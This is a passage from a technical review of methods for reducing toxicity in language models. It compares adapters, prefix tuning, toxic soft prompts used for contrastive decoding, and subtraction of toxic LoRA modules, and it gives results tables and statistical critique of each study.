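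| Weights | Toxicity probability, untreated | After web text | After self-written text | Added loss, web text | Added loss, self-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 0.012 | 0.096 |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 0.011 | 0.088 |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 0.021 | 0.095 |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 0.033 | 0.125 |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 0.155 | 0.226 |

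The untreated models are about equally toxic, but the same procedure removes less toxicity from the largest one. With text the models wrote themselves, toxicity probability fell by 27 points for the smallest model and 16 points for the largest. Most of this difference comes from the two ends of the size range. Between 357 million and 8.3 billion weights, a 23-fold increase, toxicity probabilities after treatment differ by at most two points.

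Wang and colleagues also trained the largest model with half the learning rate of the others. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, so the lower rate may explain part of the weaker detoxification. With web text, loss per token rose almost five times as much in the model with 530 billion weights as in the one with 8.3 billion, and toxicity fell less. The lower rate can't easily explain the larger rise in loss, since it should normally cause less damage.

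Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models need more text and longer training, and they tested both on the largest model. Doubling the self-written text to 100,000 documents lowered toxicity probability from 43% to 41%, while perplexity rose only from 7.86 to 7.92. Going from three to five epochs on the original 50,000 documents lowered toxicity probability to 39%, but perplexity rose steeply, as described earlier, and average accuracy on the nine unrelated tasks fell from 62.6 to 58.8. They attribute the worse perplexity and accuracy to overfitting, in which a model fits the details of its training text and does worse on other text. Overfitting is plausible with hundreds of billions of trainable weights and only 50,000 documents, and freezing most of the weights might help.

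### Adapters and prefix tuning at 1.3 billion weights

Before turning to the larger models, Wang and colleagues compared methods on the model with 1.3 billion weights, using the filtered web text. They trained the adapters and prefixes for more epochs than the full model, until their perplexity was about the same as the full model's. An adapter's size here is its inner width, m in the earlier formula, and a prefix's size is its number of vectors.

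| Method | Size | Toxicity probability | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | n/a | 59% | 10.18 |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 43% | 10.40 |
| Adapter | 256 | 46% | 10.34 |
| Adapter | 512 | 45% | 10.36 |
| Adapter | 1,024 | 45% | 10.39 |
| Prefix tuning | 128 | 49% | 10.35 |
| Prefix tuning | 256 | 48% | 10.45 |
| Prefix tuning | 512 | 50% | 10.56 |

The widest adapter reached nearly the same perplexity as full fine-tuning but left the model slightly more toxic. Narrower adapters lowered perplexity by a few hundredths of a point and were no less toxic. Wang and colleagues conclude that adapters have no significant advantage at this size. The extra epochs adapters need also weaken the case for using them to save compute, because training fewer parameters doesn't guarantee a shorter run.

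Prefix tuning did worse than adapters. Full fine-tuning lowered toxicity probability by 16 points, while the prefixes lowered it by only 9 to 11. The longest prefix did worse than the one half its length on both toxicity and perplexity. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. An adapter has about twice as many parameters as a prefix of the same nominal size, so it has more room to adapt. A long prefix also fills the model's context with irrelevant material, which hurts its predictions and slows generation. The second explanation fits these results better. Parameter count can't fully explain the gap, because an adapter of width 256 has, by their count, about as many parameters as a prefix of 512 vectors, yet it had a lower toxicity probability (46% against 50%) and a lower perplexity (10.34 against 10.56).

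This result concerns prefixes trained to imitate polite text. Other researchers have instead trained the same kind of parameters, a soft prompt, on toxic text and steered the model away from it.

### Adapters at 8.3 and 530 billion weights

For the two largest models, Wang and colleagues used adapters of width 1,024 and matched toxicity, not perplexity, to the level of full fine-tuning.

| Weights | Training text | What was trained | Toxicity probability | Held-out perplexity | Added loss (nats per token) | Average accuracy |
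|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 billion | none | nothing | 59% | 7.86 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 8.3 billion | web | all weights | 45% | 8.12 | 0.033 | 59.1 |
| 8.3 billion | web | adapter | 45% | 7.99 | 0.016 | 59.4 |
| 8.3 billion | self-written | all weights | 38% | 8.91 | 0.125 | 59.1 |
| 8.3 billion | self-written | adapter | 38% | 8.88 | 0.122 | 59.0 |
| 530 billion | none | nothing | 59% | 6.27 | 0 | 64.6 |
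| 530 billion | web | all weights | 49% | 7.32 | 0.155 | 63.4 |
| 530 billion | web | adapter | 49% | 6.69 | 0.065 | 63.7 |
| 530 billion | self-written | all weights | 43% | 7.86 | 0.226 | 62.6 |
| 530 billion | self-written | adapter | 41% | 7.22 | 0.141 | 63.3 |

In the model with 8.3 billion parameters, the adapter improved perplexity by 0.13 with web text, which is half of a small loss, and by 0.03 with self-generated text, which is too small to matter. Accuracy rose slightly in one case and fell slightly in the other.

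The adapter's advantage over full fine-tuning is much larger at 530 billion weights. With self-written text, full fine-tuning added ln(7.86/6.27) = 0.226 nats of loss per token, and the adapter added ln(7.22/6.27) = 0.141, which is 38% less. The adapter also left the model slightly less toxic than full fine-tuning did. With web text, the adapter added 58% less loss. Adapter training on self-written text still raised the model's perplexity by 15% and lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 2.0 points for full fine-tuning.

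The training text affected toxicity more than the choice between full fine-tuning and adapters did. Switching from web text to self-generated text lowered the largest model's toxicity probability by six percentage points with full fine-tuning and by eight with adapters. An adapter trained on self-generated text had lower toxicity (41% against 49%) and lower perplexity (7.22 against 7.32) than full fine-tuning on web text, with nearly equal accuracy.

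Wang and colleagues recommend training adapters on self-written text. Where perplexity is especially important, they suggest a mixture of self-written and web text. Their evidence for the mixture comes from full fine-tuning of the model with 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on the mixture produced an expected maximum toxicity of 0.46 and a perplexity of 10.67, both between the results for self-written text alone and web text alone.

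### Stopping points, adapter size and repeated runs

Even at matched toxicity, the two methods had different stopping rules. Full fine-tuning ran for three epochs, while adapter training stopped once it reached the target toxicity. Wang and colleagues measured the largest model after one, three and five epochs of full fine-tuning and found that toxicity fell steeply at first, with little increase in perplexity. Later epochs reduced toxicity less and harmed the model more. Stopping full fine-tuning shortly before the third epoch might therefore have left toxicity almost as low, with noticeably lower perplexity. They plot this curve for full fine-tuning but not for adapters, so the comparison between the methods uses only one stopping point for each text.

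The clear gain also comes from only one model. Wang and colleagues say that the improvement increases with size, but with self-written text it is 0.03 at 8.3 billion weights and 0.64 at 530 billion, and they tested no model in between, so it is unclear where the increase begins. Full fine-tuning also damaged the largest model unusually badly. If the cause was a poor learning rate or number of epochs for that model, better settings would shrink the adapter's advantage.

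The adapters were smaller relative to the larger models. Assuming two adapters per layer, as in the design of Houlsby and colleagues, a width of 1,024 adds about 15% to the parameters of the model with 1.3 billion weights, 8% at 8.3 billion and 1.7% at 530 billion. The gain was biggest in the largest model, where the adapters were relatively smallest, and a tighter limit on the update may be part of the reason. That model's adapters still had roughly 8.8 billion trainable parameters in total, more than the entire second-largest model.

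Wang and colleagues also do not report how much the results vary when training is repeated. They answered on the NeurIPS conference checklist that they report error bars, but the standard deviations they cite measure variation across prompts and generated sentences. With about 100,000 prompts and a standard deviation near 0.25, the uncertainty in expected maximum toxicity from the choice of prompts is below 0.001. Training again with another random seed could change the result by far more. *UniDetox*, which used much smaller models, reports means and standard deviations over five seeds.

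Repeating a run at this scale takes a lot of hardware. Wang and colleagues report that the model with 530 billion weights needs 16 large GPUs to generate text but 280 for backward propagation, the part of training that calculates how each weight should change. Adapters reduce the number of weights to update, but training them still requires backward propagation through the frozen layers. Wang and colleagues count the parameters saved but give no figures for memory or training time. Outside researchers would also have to work out some details themselves, because the guide to the released code, *SGEAT* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022), covers full fine-tuning of the model with 1.3 billion weights and has no step for adapters.

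Random variation still probably doesn't explain the whole perplexity gain at 530 billion parameters. The adapter's loss was lower by 0.090 nats per token with web text and 0.085 with self-generated text, so two separate pairs of runs gave similar gains. The three adapter widths tested at 1.3 billion parameters differed by only 0.005 nats.

The adapter's 0.7-point accuracy advantage over full fine-tuning with self-written text is less certain, because one task distorts the average. HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, has two possible answers, and the smaller models score about 50%, no better than guessing. The largest model scored 58.6% before treatment, 59.7% after full fine-tuning and 51.9% with the adapter. Full fine-tuning on the doubled text also lowered the score to 51.8%, so the drop probably has little to do with adapters. Over the other eight tasks, average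 accuracy was 65.3% before treatment, 63.0% after full fine-tuning and 64.7% with the adapter. On LAMBADA, the test of completing a passage, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by five points and the adapter by one. Leaving out HANS widens the adapter's lead from 0.7 points to 1.7, and since a single task can change the gap that much, a difference of 0.7 points is weak evidence by itself.

### Human ratings

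Perspective both filtered the training text and scored the results, so human ratings are a useful check. Wang and colleagues gave 300 prompts, a quarter of them toxic, to 19 original and treated models, and allowed up to 100 tokens per continuation to avoid unfinished sentences. For each prompt and model, they kept the continuation that Perspective scored as most toxic out of 25, which gave 5,700 in total. Five workers from a pool of 187 on Amazon's crowdsourcing site rated each one. A model's human score is the average share of raters who called its text toxic.

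Human and Perspective scores ranked the 19 models in nearly the same order, as the correlation of 0.97 mentioned earlier implies. They differed more on how much detoxification reduced toxicity. Wang and colleagues report that training the model with 530 billion weights on text it had written itself lowered the human score from 0.42 to 0.38, or about a tenth, and the Perspective score from 0.57 to 0.46, or almost a fifth. Both drops were the same whether they trained all the weights or only an adapter.

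These ratings support the finding that the adapter and fully trained versions are equally toxic at 530 billion parameters, since the raters scored them the same. At 8.3 billion parameters, the adapter version scored 0.33 and the fully trained one 0.36, but with 300 prompts this gap could easily be due to chance. Because the Perspective classifier picked the continuations, the raters had little opportunity to find abuse that it misses.

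Perspective produced many false alarms. For the least toxic system, which combined self-written text with DExperts, about 34% of the continuations that Perspective scored as toxic seemed harmless to a majority of raters. The document in the pretraining corpus with the highest Perspective toxicity score, 0.993, was an advertisement for house cleaners in Hertfordshire, possibly because it contained the phrase "spick and span", whose first word resembles an ethnic slur.

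### Text about different groups

A filter with such errors can also remove harmless text about particular groups of people. Following Welbl and colleagues, Wang and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors and about people of four ethnic backgrounds. They tested the 1.3-billion-parameter model after full fine-tuning on self-generated text, but did not report these figures for adapters.

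| Subject of the text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 11.6 | 12.7 | 9.5% |
| Female actors | 11.4 | 12.4 | 8.8% |
| European Americans | 13.9 | 15.1 | 8.6% |
| Asian Americans | 13.5 | 14.8 | 9.6% |
| African Americans | 14.1 | 15.4 | 9.2% |
| Hispanic Americans | 15.6 | 17.2 | 10.3% |

Perplexity rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, by 1.6 points compared with 1.2 or 1.3 for the other ethnic groups. Part of this difference reflects a higher starting perplexity, and the relative increases are similar. Wang and colleagues suspect that the bias comes mainly from pretraining, because the untreated model already predicted this text worst. Training on text the model wrote itself could then preserve the bias, since a model that has learned little about a group will probably write little about it and cannot learn more from its own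 output.

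## A soft prompt trained to be toxic, then steered away from

Wang and colleagues trained prefixes to imitate polite text, but these removed less toxicity than adapters or full fine-tuning. Niu and colleagues at Salesforce instead trained a soft prompt on toxic text. A frozen model tends to continue any text abusively when this soft prompt is placed before its input. Their method, DetoxiGen, runs the model with and without the soft prompt and avoids the words that the soft prompt makes more likely.

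### Training on toxic comments only

The soft prompt has 100 trainable vectors. On GPT-2 large, each vector has 1,280 numbers, so training adjusts 128,000 numbers, equal to about 0.02% of the model's 774 million weights. DExperts, which also steers away from a toxic model, keeps two additional models in memory.

The training text came from a public collection of online comments with human toxicity labels. Niu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if more than half of its annotators did, which gave about 160,000 toxic comments and 1.4 million others. They trained the soft prompt on only the toxic comments, using next-token prediction.

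Using only toxic text makes the data easier to collect, but the soft prompt also learns the general style of online comments, so steering away from it probably means avoiding that style too. In DExperts, the expert and anti-expert both train on comments, so much of the shared style should cancel out. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, ran DExperts on GPT-2 large with and without its expert. On non-toxic prompts, removing the expert raised toxicity probability from 10.4% to 18.2% and worsened output perplexity from 13.50 to 16.07.

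### One step of generation

At each step, the model computes ordinary next-token probabilities, P_gen, and a second set with the soft prompt in place, P_det. DetoxiGen combines them as follows:

P = P_gen + α(P_gen − P_det)

The number α sets the steering strength. Only the likeliest tokens take part, those whose ordinary probabilities add up to 0.9. Some results fall below 0 or above 1, so DetoxiGen clips them to that range and rescales them to sum to one. Here is a step with α = 5 and three invented candidates:

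| Candidate | P_gen | P_det | P before clipping | After clipping | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 |

DetoxiGen removes a candidate word when P_det is at least (1 + α)/α times P_gen. With α = 5, this ratio is 1.2, so it removes any word the soft prompt makes at least 20% more likely, even if the word isn't rude. DExperts multiplies probabilities instead, so it can make a word very rare but never impossible. Niu and colleagues used probabilities because they did better than logits in early experiments.

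The formula also protects words the model is sure of. P_det cannot exceed 1, so with α = 5 a word with an ordinary probability above 5/6 is always kept.

### Results on GPT-2 large

Niu and colleagues tested DetoxiGen with α = 5 on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.45 |
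| Domain-adaptive training, all weights | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 |
| DetoxiGen | 0.254 | 11.5% | 27.54 |

Output perplexity rose by only 8%, and the variety of two-word and three-word sequences did not fall, so repetition doesn't explain the fluency score.

The reduction in toxicity is probably somewhat smaller than in the table, because the baseline scores appear to come from the 2021 DExperts paper and so from an older version of Perspective. On a separate sample of 1,000 prompts, Niu and colleagues report a toxicity probability of 40.0% for untreated GPT-2 large, 12 points lower than in the table. Chance could explain a difference of two or three points between the samples, but not 12, so a version of Perspective that gives lower scores is the likelier cause. DetoxiGen lowers toxicity probability by 71% from the 40.0% baseline, compared with 78% from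 the table's baseline.

The same problem undermines the comparison with DExperts. The two methods differ by only 1.3 points, and rescoring the old DExperts output could easily reverse their order. The perplexity comparison is safer because it doesn't depend on Perspective.

### Steering strength

On the smaller sample, Niu and colleagues tried every whole-number strength from 1 to 9 on GPT-2 large and on Llama-2-7B, a newer model with seven billion weights. The table gives toxicity probability and output perplexity for some of these settings. A different model scored perplexity for each of the two, so perplexities can be compared only within a column.

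| α | GPT-2 large, toxicity | GPT-2 large, perplexity | Llama-2-7B, toxicity | Llama-2-7B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 40.0% | 25.05 | 28.5% | 19.65 |
| 1 | 17.2% | 22.47 | 16.0% | 19.88 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 24.66 | 10.8% | 21.20 |
| 5 | 11.5% | 26.65 | 10.4% | 22.31 |
| 9 | 10.8% | 29.59 | 9.7% | 23.88 |

On GPT-2 large, the weakest setting, α = 1, achieves four fifths of the toxicity reduction seen at α = 5. Output perplexity is also lower than for the untreated model, but that doesn't mean the text is better, because removing some candidate tokens concentrates probability on the rest and makes the text more predictable.

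Niu and colleagues chose α = 5 as the point beyond which stronger steering reduces toxicity little further, but the evidence for that exact value is weak. On GPT-2 large, α values of 4, 5 and 6 gave toxicity probabilities of 12.7%, 11.5% and 12.8%, and with 1,000 prompts each figure has a standard error of about one percentage point. On Llama-2-7B, α = 3 reduces toxicity almost as much as α = 5, with lower perplexity.

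### Larger models and borrowed detoxifiers

DetoxiGen also lowered the toxicity probability of the larger Llama-2 models, from 27.5% to 11.2% with 13 billion weights and from 27.6% to 15.7% with 70 billion, while output perplexity rose by 17% and 19% respectively. The weaker effect on the largest model resembles what Wang and colleagues found with domain-adaptive training. But DetoxiGen's strength of 5 was chosen on much smaller models and might not suit a larger one.

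A developer might prefer to train one small toxic model and use it to steer larger ones, since a small model runs faster. Niu and colleagues tested this by pairing models of different sizes. These are their results for GPT-2 large:

| Model with the toxic soft prompt | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 25.05 |
| GPT-2 small | 21.5% | 25.77 |
| GPT-2 medium | 19.7% | 27.57 |
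| GPT-2 large | 11.5% | 27.54 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.5% | 37.08 |

Niu and colleagues tested seven models, and each had the lowest expected maximum toxicity when steered by a toxic copy of itself. They suggest that the two sets of probabilities are more compatible when they come from the same weights. When the weights are shared, P_gen and P_det differ only because of the soft prompt. With two different models, the difference also reflects what one has learned and the other hasn't. A larger toxic model often gives a sensible next word more probability than the smaller model does, and the formula then penalises that word. This would explain why steering GPT-2 small with GPT-2 XL raised perplexity from 49.90 to 91.02.

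Niu and colleagues add that shared weights also give the best perplexity, but their figures show this for only three of the seven models. For GPT-2 large, the small toxic model harmed fluency less but also removed much less toxicity.

### General ability and running cost

Niu and colleagues report neither held-out perplexity nor capability scores. Held-out perplexity would be infinite for DetoxiGen as designed, because it gives some words zero probability. Capability scores would be easy to collect. The formula never removes a word whose ordinary probability is above 5/6, so confident answers might survive, but a less certain answer could be removed if the soft prompt made it more likely.

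The experiments show that a very small trained part is enough for strong detoxification. They do not compare the soft prompt with a fully fine-tuned toxic model under the same formula, so they don't show whether it matches full fine-tuning or does less damage.

Sharing the weights saves memory but not computation, because each new token needs two passes through the model, one with the soft prompt and one without. A server can process both in one batch, but it still does about twice the work. Niu and colleagues give no timings. *UniDetox* uses the contrast with a toxic model only to generate 640 training texts. Other models then train on those texts and need no second pass when they generate text.

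### Contrastive prefixes

Toxic text can also help during training alone. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, trained a polite prefix and a toxic prefix together on a frozen GPT-2 medium. Each prefix learned to predict comments of its own kind, as in ordinary prefix tuning. An extra loss compared the two prefixes on every comment x:

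L = −log [p(x | right prefix) / (p(x | polite prefix) + p(x | toxic prefix))]

If the right prefix makes a comment twice as probable as the wrong one does, the fraction is 2/3 and the loss is 0.41. Training lowers the loss by widening this gap, so the polite prefix also learns to make toxic comments less probable. The toxic prefix isn't used in generation, so the model needs only one pass per token. A completion took 0.643 seconds, compared with 0.507 for the untreated model.

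| Method | Toxicity | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 medium | 57.4% | 37.18 |
| Written instruction | 62.3% | 39.00 |
| Ordinary prefix tuning | 51.7% | 78.67 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 21.7% | 85.34 |
| Contrastive prefixes, 24 examples of each kind | 18.8% | 95.34 |

The most useful comparison is with ordinary prefix tuning, which differs only in lacking the extra loss. Adding that loss lowered toxicity by another 30 points and raised perplexity by less than 7. Qian and colleagues explain that detoxification requires a model to avoid certain words in certain contexts, which a model doesn't learn well from examples of polite text alone.

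Ordinary prefix tuning already produced most of the rise in perplexity, so the contrast isn't the main cause. The prefixes may push the output towards the style of online comments. The test used only 203 prompts, chosen because they tend to provoke toxic text, so its percentages are not comparable with those for DetoxiGen.

### Prefixes that the model writes itself

Yi and colleagues' method requires no training. For each prompt, it samples several continuations and uses the same model to check each one for six kinds of toxicity, including threats and insults. The worst continuation of each kind becomes a negative prefix, and the least toxic one becomes a positive prefix. The method places each prefix before the original prompt and compares the resulting outputs of the attention layers. It then merges the differences into a toxic direction and subtracts that from the attention outputs for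 the original prompt.

On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability for GPT-2 large fell from 38.9% to 15.4%, but output perplexity rose from 12.01 to 21.98 and the text became less varied. An earlier method with one fixed negative prefix reached 17.5% with a perplexity of 14.10, so tailoring the prefixes to each prompt reduced toxicity slightly but raised perplexity considerably. DExperts did better than both, with a toxicity probability of 10.4% and a perplexity of 13.50. Generation with the tailored prefixes also takes a lot of compute, because each step processes six negative versions of the prompt, one positive version and the original.

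The method depends on the model's ability to recognise toxic text, which varies. On a set of adversarial questions, a chat version of Llama-2 agreed with Llama Guard about general toxicity only 37% of the time. On those questions, the method lowered toxicity probability from 32.1% to 10.0%, but the share of exchanges that Llama Guard classified as toxic rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.8%. Yi and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard's classifications depend partly on style.

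### Opposite soft prompts for chat models

For dangerous requests, steering away from a harmful soft prompt seems to require a safe one as well. In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained one soft prompt to make a frozen chat model refuse harmful requests and another to make it comply. They then subtracted half of the logits produced with the second prompt from those produced with the first. Training used 600 responses and took less than three minutes per model. Across seven models and five sets of harmful requests, 92% of responses were harmless, compared with 71% when the models were given a written safety instruction instead.

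They also tested the harmful soft prompt without a safety prompt. On a version of Llama-2 tuned without safety examples, only 15% to 19% of responses were harmless on three of the test sets, compared with 82% to 87% when a written safety instruction was added and 93% to 96% with the trained safety prompt. A model that already complies with harmful requests gives similar answers with and without the harmful prompt, so steering away from that prompt changes little. DetoxiGen has an easier task, since most continuations of a harmless sentence are already polite.

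Zhao and colleagues tested general ability on only 100 instructions from each of two benchmarks. ChatGPT judged the answers of three models against those of an older OpenAI model. Two of the three did as well as before, while the third's win rate fell from 92% to 85%, which could be due to chance.

### Soft prompts since 2025

Recent work has moved back towards training soft prompts for safe output, now with toxic text as a counterexample. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained a soft prompt of 50 vectors, about 0.003% of the size of Llama-2-7B, that a vendor could send to customers as a safety update. They first trained it to imitate a detoxified model's responses, then used preference training to make those responses more likely relative to the original model's toxic ones. Imitation alone kept the text fluent but brought limited safety gains, while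 preference training alone made the text safer but less fluent.

The combination substantially lowered toxicity on prompts chosen to provoke it, and its output perplexity was similar to the detoxified model's. A written instruction to be safe barely helped. Arif and colleagues report safety gains comparable to LoRA's with about 200 times fewer parameters. The soft prompt also needs only one pass per token, unlike DetoxiGen.

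A soft prompt is the same for every request, but a program can adjust the vectors of each user's prompt separately. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, add random noise to these vectors, score the resulting continuations with Perspective, and move the vectors in the direction that lowers the score, repeating until it is below 0.5. For GPT-2 large, the share of provocative prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of three fell from 63.9% to 0.3%, and output perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53.

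The low rate is partly built in, because the search continues until Perspective rates the text as non-toxic or the attempts run out. The method still did better than its rivals at similar perplexity when the text was checked with Detoxify. The search can take up to nine seconds per request. Saglam and Kalogerias sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model pick its most likely token almost every time. In this setting, DExperts lowered the rate only to 56.2%. They did not test DetoxiGen, so it is unclear whether its results also depend on more random sampling.

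Soft prompts can also measure toxicity. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes 32 trained vectors that help a frozen model score chatbot conversations as human annotators would. Perspective is about to close, and this method could be a cheap way to build a substitute.

A written prompt can produce a toxic copy of a model without training. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, ran three parallel copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one with the plain prompt, one prompted towards the desired style and one prompted towards a toxic style, and combined their logits as in DExperts. They aimed to match the toxicity levels of responses that individual users had preferred. Steering reduced the average error by 29%, while placing instructions and examples before the prompt reduced it by 47%. However, steering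 preserved more accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where the instructions and examples led to the lowest accuracy of all seven methods.

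## A LoRA trained on toxic text and subtracted from the model

DetoxiGen uses its toxic soft prompt throughout generation, and each new token takes two passes through the model. A developer can instead subtract a toxic module from the model's weights once and then delete the module. The edited model runs at the original model's speed and needs no second copy.

### Task arithmetic

Researchers introduced this kind of subtraction in 2022 under the name task arithmetic, at first for full fine-tuning. The developer deliberately fine-tunes a model on toxic text, which turns its weights Φ into Φ + ΔΦ. The change ΔΦ is known as a task vector. The developer then goes back to the original weights and moves them the opposite way:

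Φ_new = Φ − λΔΦ

The number λ sets the strength of the subtraction. If toxic training moves a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, the change is 0.04, and subtracting it at λ = 0.5 lowers the original 0.30 to 0.28. The same calculation applies to every weight, with no further training.

The method relies on small weight changes having roughly proportional effects on log probabilities. If toxic training doubles the probability of an insult, an equal step in the opposite direction should roughly halve it. *UniDetox* uses this approximation to connect subtraction with the contrast between an ordinary and a toxic model. When a model trains on text that is much more probable under the ordinary model than under the toxic one, its weights tend to move away from the toxic task vector, which has a similar effect to subtracting the vector.

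The approximation holds only near the original weights, so a large λ may ruin the model's grammar while removing its insults. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists subtraction as a basic way to remove toxic language and warns that larger values of λ can harm the model's general abilities.

### Reversing LoRA and (IA)³

Zhang and colleagues adapted task arithmetic to small trained modules in 2023. For LoRA, the obvious approach of flipping the sign of every trained number fails, because the two minus signs cancel:

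(−B)(−A)x = BAx

Negating both LoRA matrices, A and B, gives the toxic model again, because (−B)(−A)x = BAx. Zhang and colleagues therefore negate only B, which gives (−B)Ax = −BAx. Negating only A would work equally well. At strength λ, the layer computes Wx − λBAx, where W is the frozen weight matrix.

(IA)³ needs a different rule. Its vector l changes an activation h by (l − 1)h, and subtracting this change gives

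h − (l − 1)h = (2 − l)h

so l becomes 2 − l. If toxic training raised an activation by 20%, with a multiplier of 1.2, the reversed module lowers it by 20%, with a multiplier of 0.8. Simply flipping the sign would give −1.2, which turns the activation upside down.

Zhang and colleagues also tried simply flipping the signs of all the trained parameters in both methods. Flipping both LoRA matrices left the model exactly as toxic as before. Flipping the (IA)³ vectors raised perplexity to 844 at full strength and to three billion at λ = 0.1. The weaker setting probably did more damage because it scaled the multiplier itself, which shrank the activations to almost nothing. None of the text at λ = 0.1 counted as toxic, so measuring toxicity alone would not have revealed that the model was ruined.

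### The test on GPT-2 large

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues trained three toxic versions of GPT-2 large on 32,464 online comments with toxicity labels above 0.8, using full fine-tuning, LoRA with rank 8, and (IA)³. LoRA, applied to the query and value matrices, trained about 1.5 million parameters, or 0.2% of the model's size. (IA)³ trained fewer than 300,000.

They then subtracted each change from the original model and sampled 1,000 sentences, all from the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial". They counted a sentence as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.8. The toxicity figure is the share of all sentences that were toxic, so it is not comparable with the toxicity probabilities in earlier tables. They measured perplexity on held-out Wikipedia articles.

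| Method | Toxic sentences after toxic training | Strength of subtraction | Toxic sentences after subtraction | Perplexity after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated GPT-2 large | n/a | n/a | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.2% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| LoRA | 34.3% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 16.67 |
| (IA)³ | 20.5% | 0.6 | 0.9% | 16.92 |

(The untreated model's figures stand in the last two columns for comparison.)

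LoRA learned less toxicity than full fine-tuning, but subtracting it removed more toxicity and raised perplexity by less than half as much. (IA)³ learned the least of the three, and subtracting it also removed more toxicity than subtracting the full fine-tuning update, at about the same perplexity.

LoRA's 0.1% comes from a single toxic sentence, so its rate over a much larger sample could be as high as about 0.6%. For full fine-tuning, which produced 20 toxic sentences, the plausible range is about 1.2% to 3.1%. These ranges don't overlap, so sampling chance doesn't explain LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning. The gap between (IA)³, with 9 toxic sentences, and full fine-tuning is of borderline statistical significance.

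The strengths differ because Zhang and colleagues tuned λ separately for each method. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and chose the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original. Full fine-tuning reached this limit at λ = 0.5, while LoRA went up to λ = 1 with less than half of the allowed increase in perplexity. Separate tuning is reasonable because it compares the remaining toxicity under the same limit on perplexity.

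But Zhang and colleagues trained only one toxic model per method. Full fine-tuning made five passes over the comments, while LoRA and (IA)³ made ten, with a learning rate 50 times as high. Small modules usually need higher learning rates, but full fine-tuning with fewer passes or a lower rate might have produced a change that they could subtract at full strength without damaging the model. Wang and colleagues had found no such advantage for adapters at matched perplexity.

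Zhang and colleagues suggest that their small modules do less damage because they change far fewer parameters. This can't be the whole explanation, because (IA)³ has about a fifth as many trainable parameters as LoRA, but its perplexity rose almost to the allowed limit at λ = 0.6 and it removed less toxicity than LoRA. Zhang and colleagues also call the full fine-tuning results "not directly comparable" with the others, since their purpose was to combine small modules.

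Using a single prompt may matter more than any of this. The prompt reads like the start of an online comment, and the toxic modules were trained on online comments, so subtracting a module may steer the model away from comments in general. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, plain GPT-2 continues the prompt by scolding a forum member, while the model with the subtracted LoRA writes about a festival where children can enjoy art. Changing the subject this way lowers toxicity, but it might not help with other kinds of prompts.

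The perplexity test has the same weakness. Encyclopedia articles are very different from online comments, so a model could become much worse at informal writing without much change in its perplexity on Wikipedia. Perplexity on polite comments would be a better test. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure capability scores on GPT-2.

### Subtraction in a chat model

Zhang and colleagues also applied subtraction to Alpaca-LoRA, a version of the language model LLaMA fine-tuned with a LoRA to follow instructions. They needed toxic answers to instructions, so they took toxic comments and asked ChatGPT to write an instruction that each comment might answer, which gave 26,792 pairs.

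Subtracting a toxic LoRA from the plain LLaMA would not have produced a chat model, so they started from Alpaca's own module, θ, and continued training it on the toxic pairs to get θ_toxic. They then subtracted only what the second round of training had changed:

θ_new = θ − λ(θ_toxic − θ) = (1 + λ)θ − λθ_toxic

With λ = 0.4, the new module is 1.4 times the original minus 0.4 times the toxic one. The new module was tested on 100 toxic and 100 normal instructions.

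| Measure | Alpaca-LoRA | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic answers to toxic instructions | 20% | 6% |
| Toxic answers to normal instructions | 0% | 0% |
| Helpfulness on toxic instructions, out of 10 | 6.85 | 7.13 |
| Helpfulness on normal instructions, out of 10 | 7.87 | 7.63 |

GPT-4 gave the helpfulness scores. Human raters compared pairs of answers and also found a small loss on normal instructions, preferring the edited model in 27% of cases and the original in 31%, with the rest tied. On toxic instructions, they preferred the edited model by 36% to 24%. The raters were the researchers themselves, although they saw the answers in random order.

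The fall from 20 toxic answers to 6 is probably not due to chance, but the small loss of helpfulness could be. The "toxic" instructions were often mild, because an instruction needed a Detoxify score of only 0.01 to count as toxic. In one example the edited model declined to insult someone, which surprised Zhang and colleagues because the training data contained nothing similar.

This experiment shows that subtraction can work on a model that follows instructions. It includes no fully fine-tuned model, so it can't show whether LoRA does less damage than full fine-tuning. The test also did not cover mathematics or reasoning, and helpfulness ratings could easily miss a loss of skill in either.

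### The ordinary skill inside a toxic module

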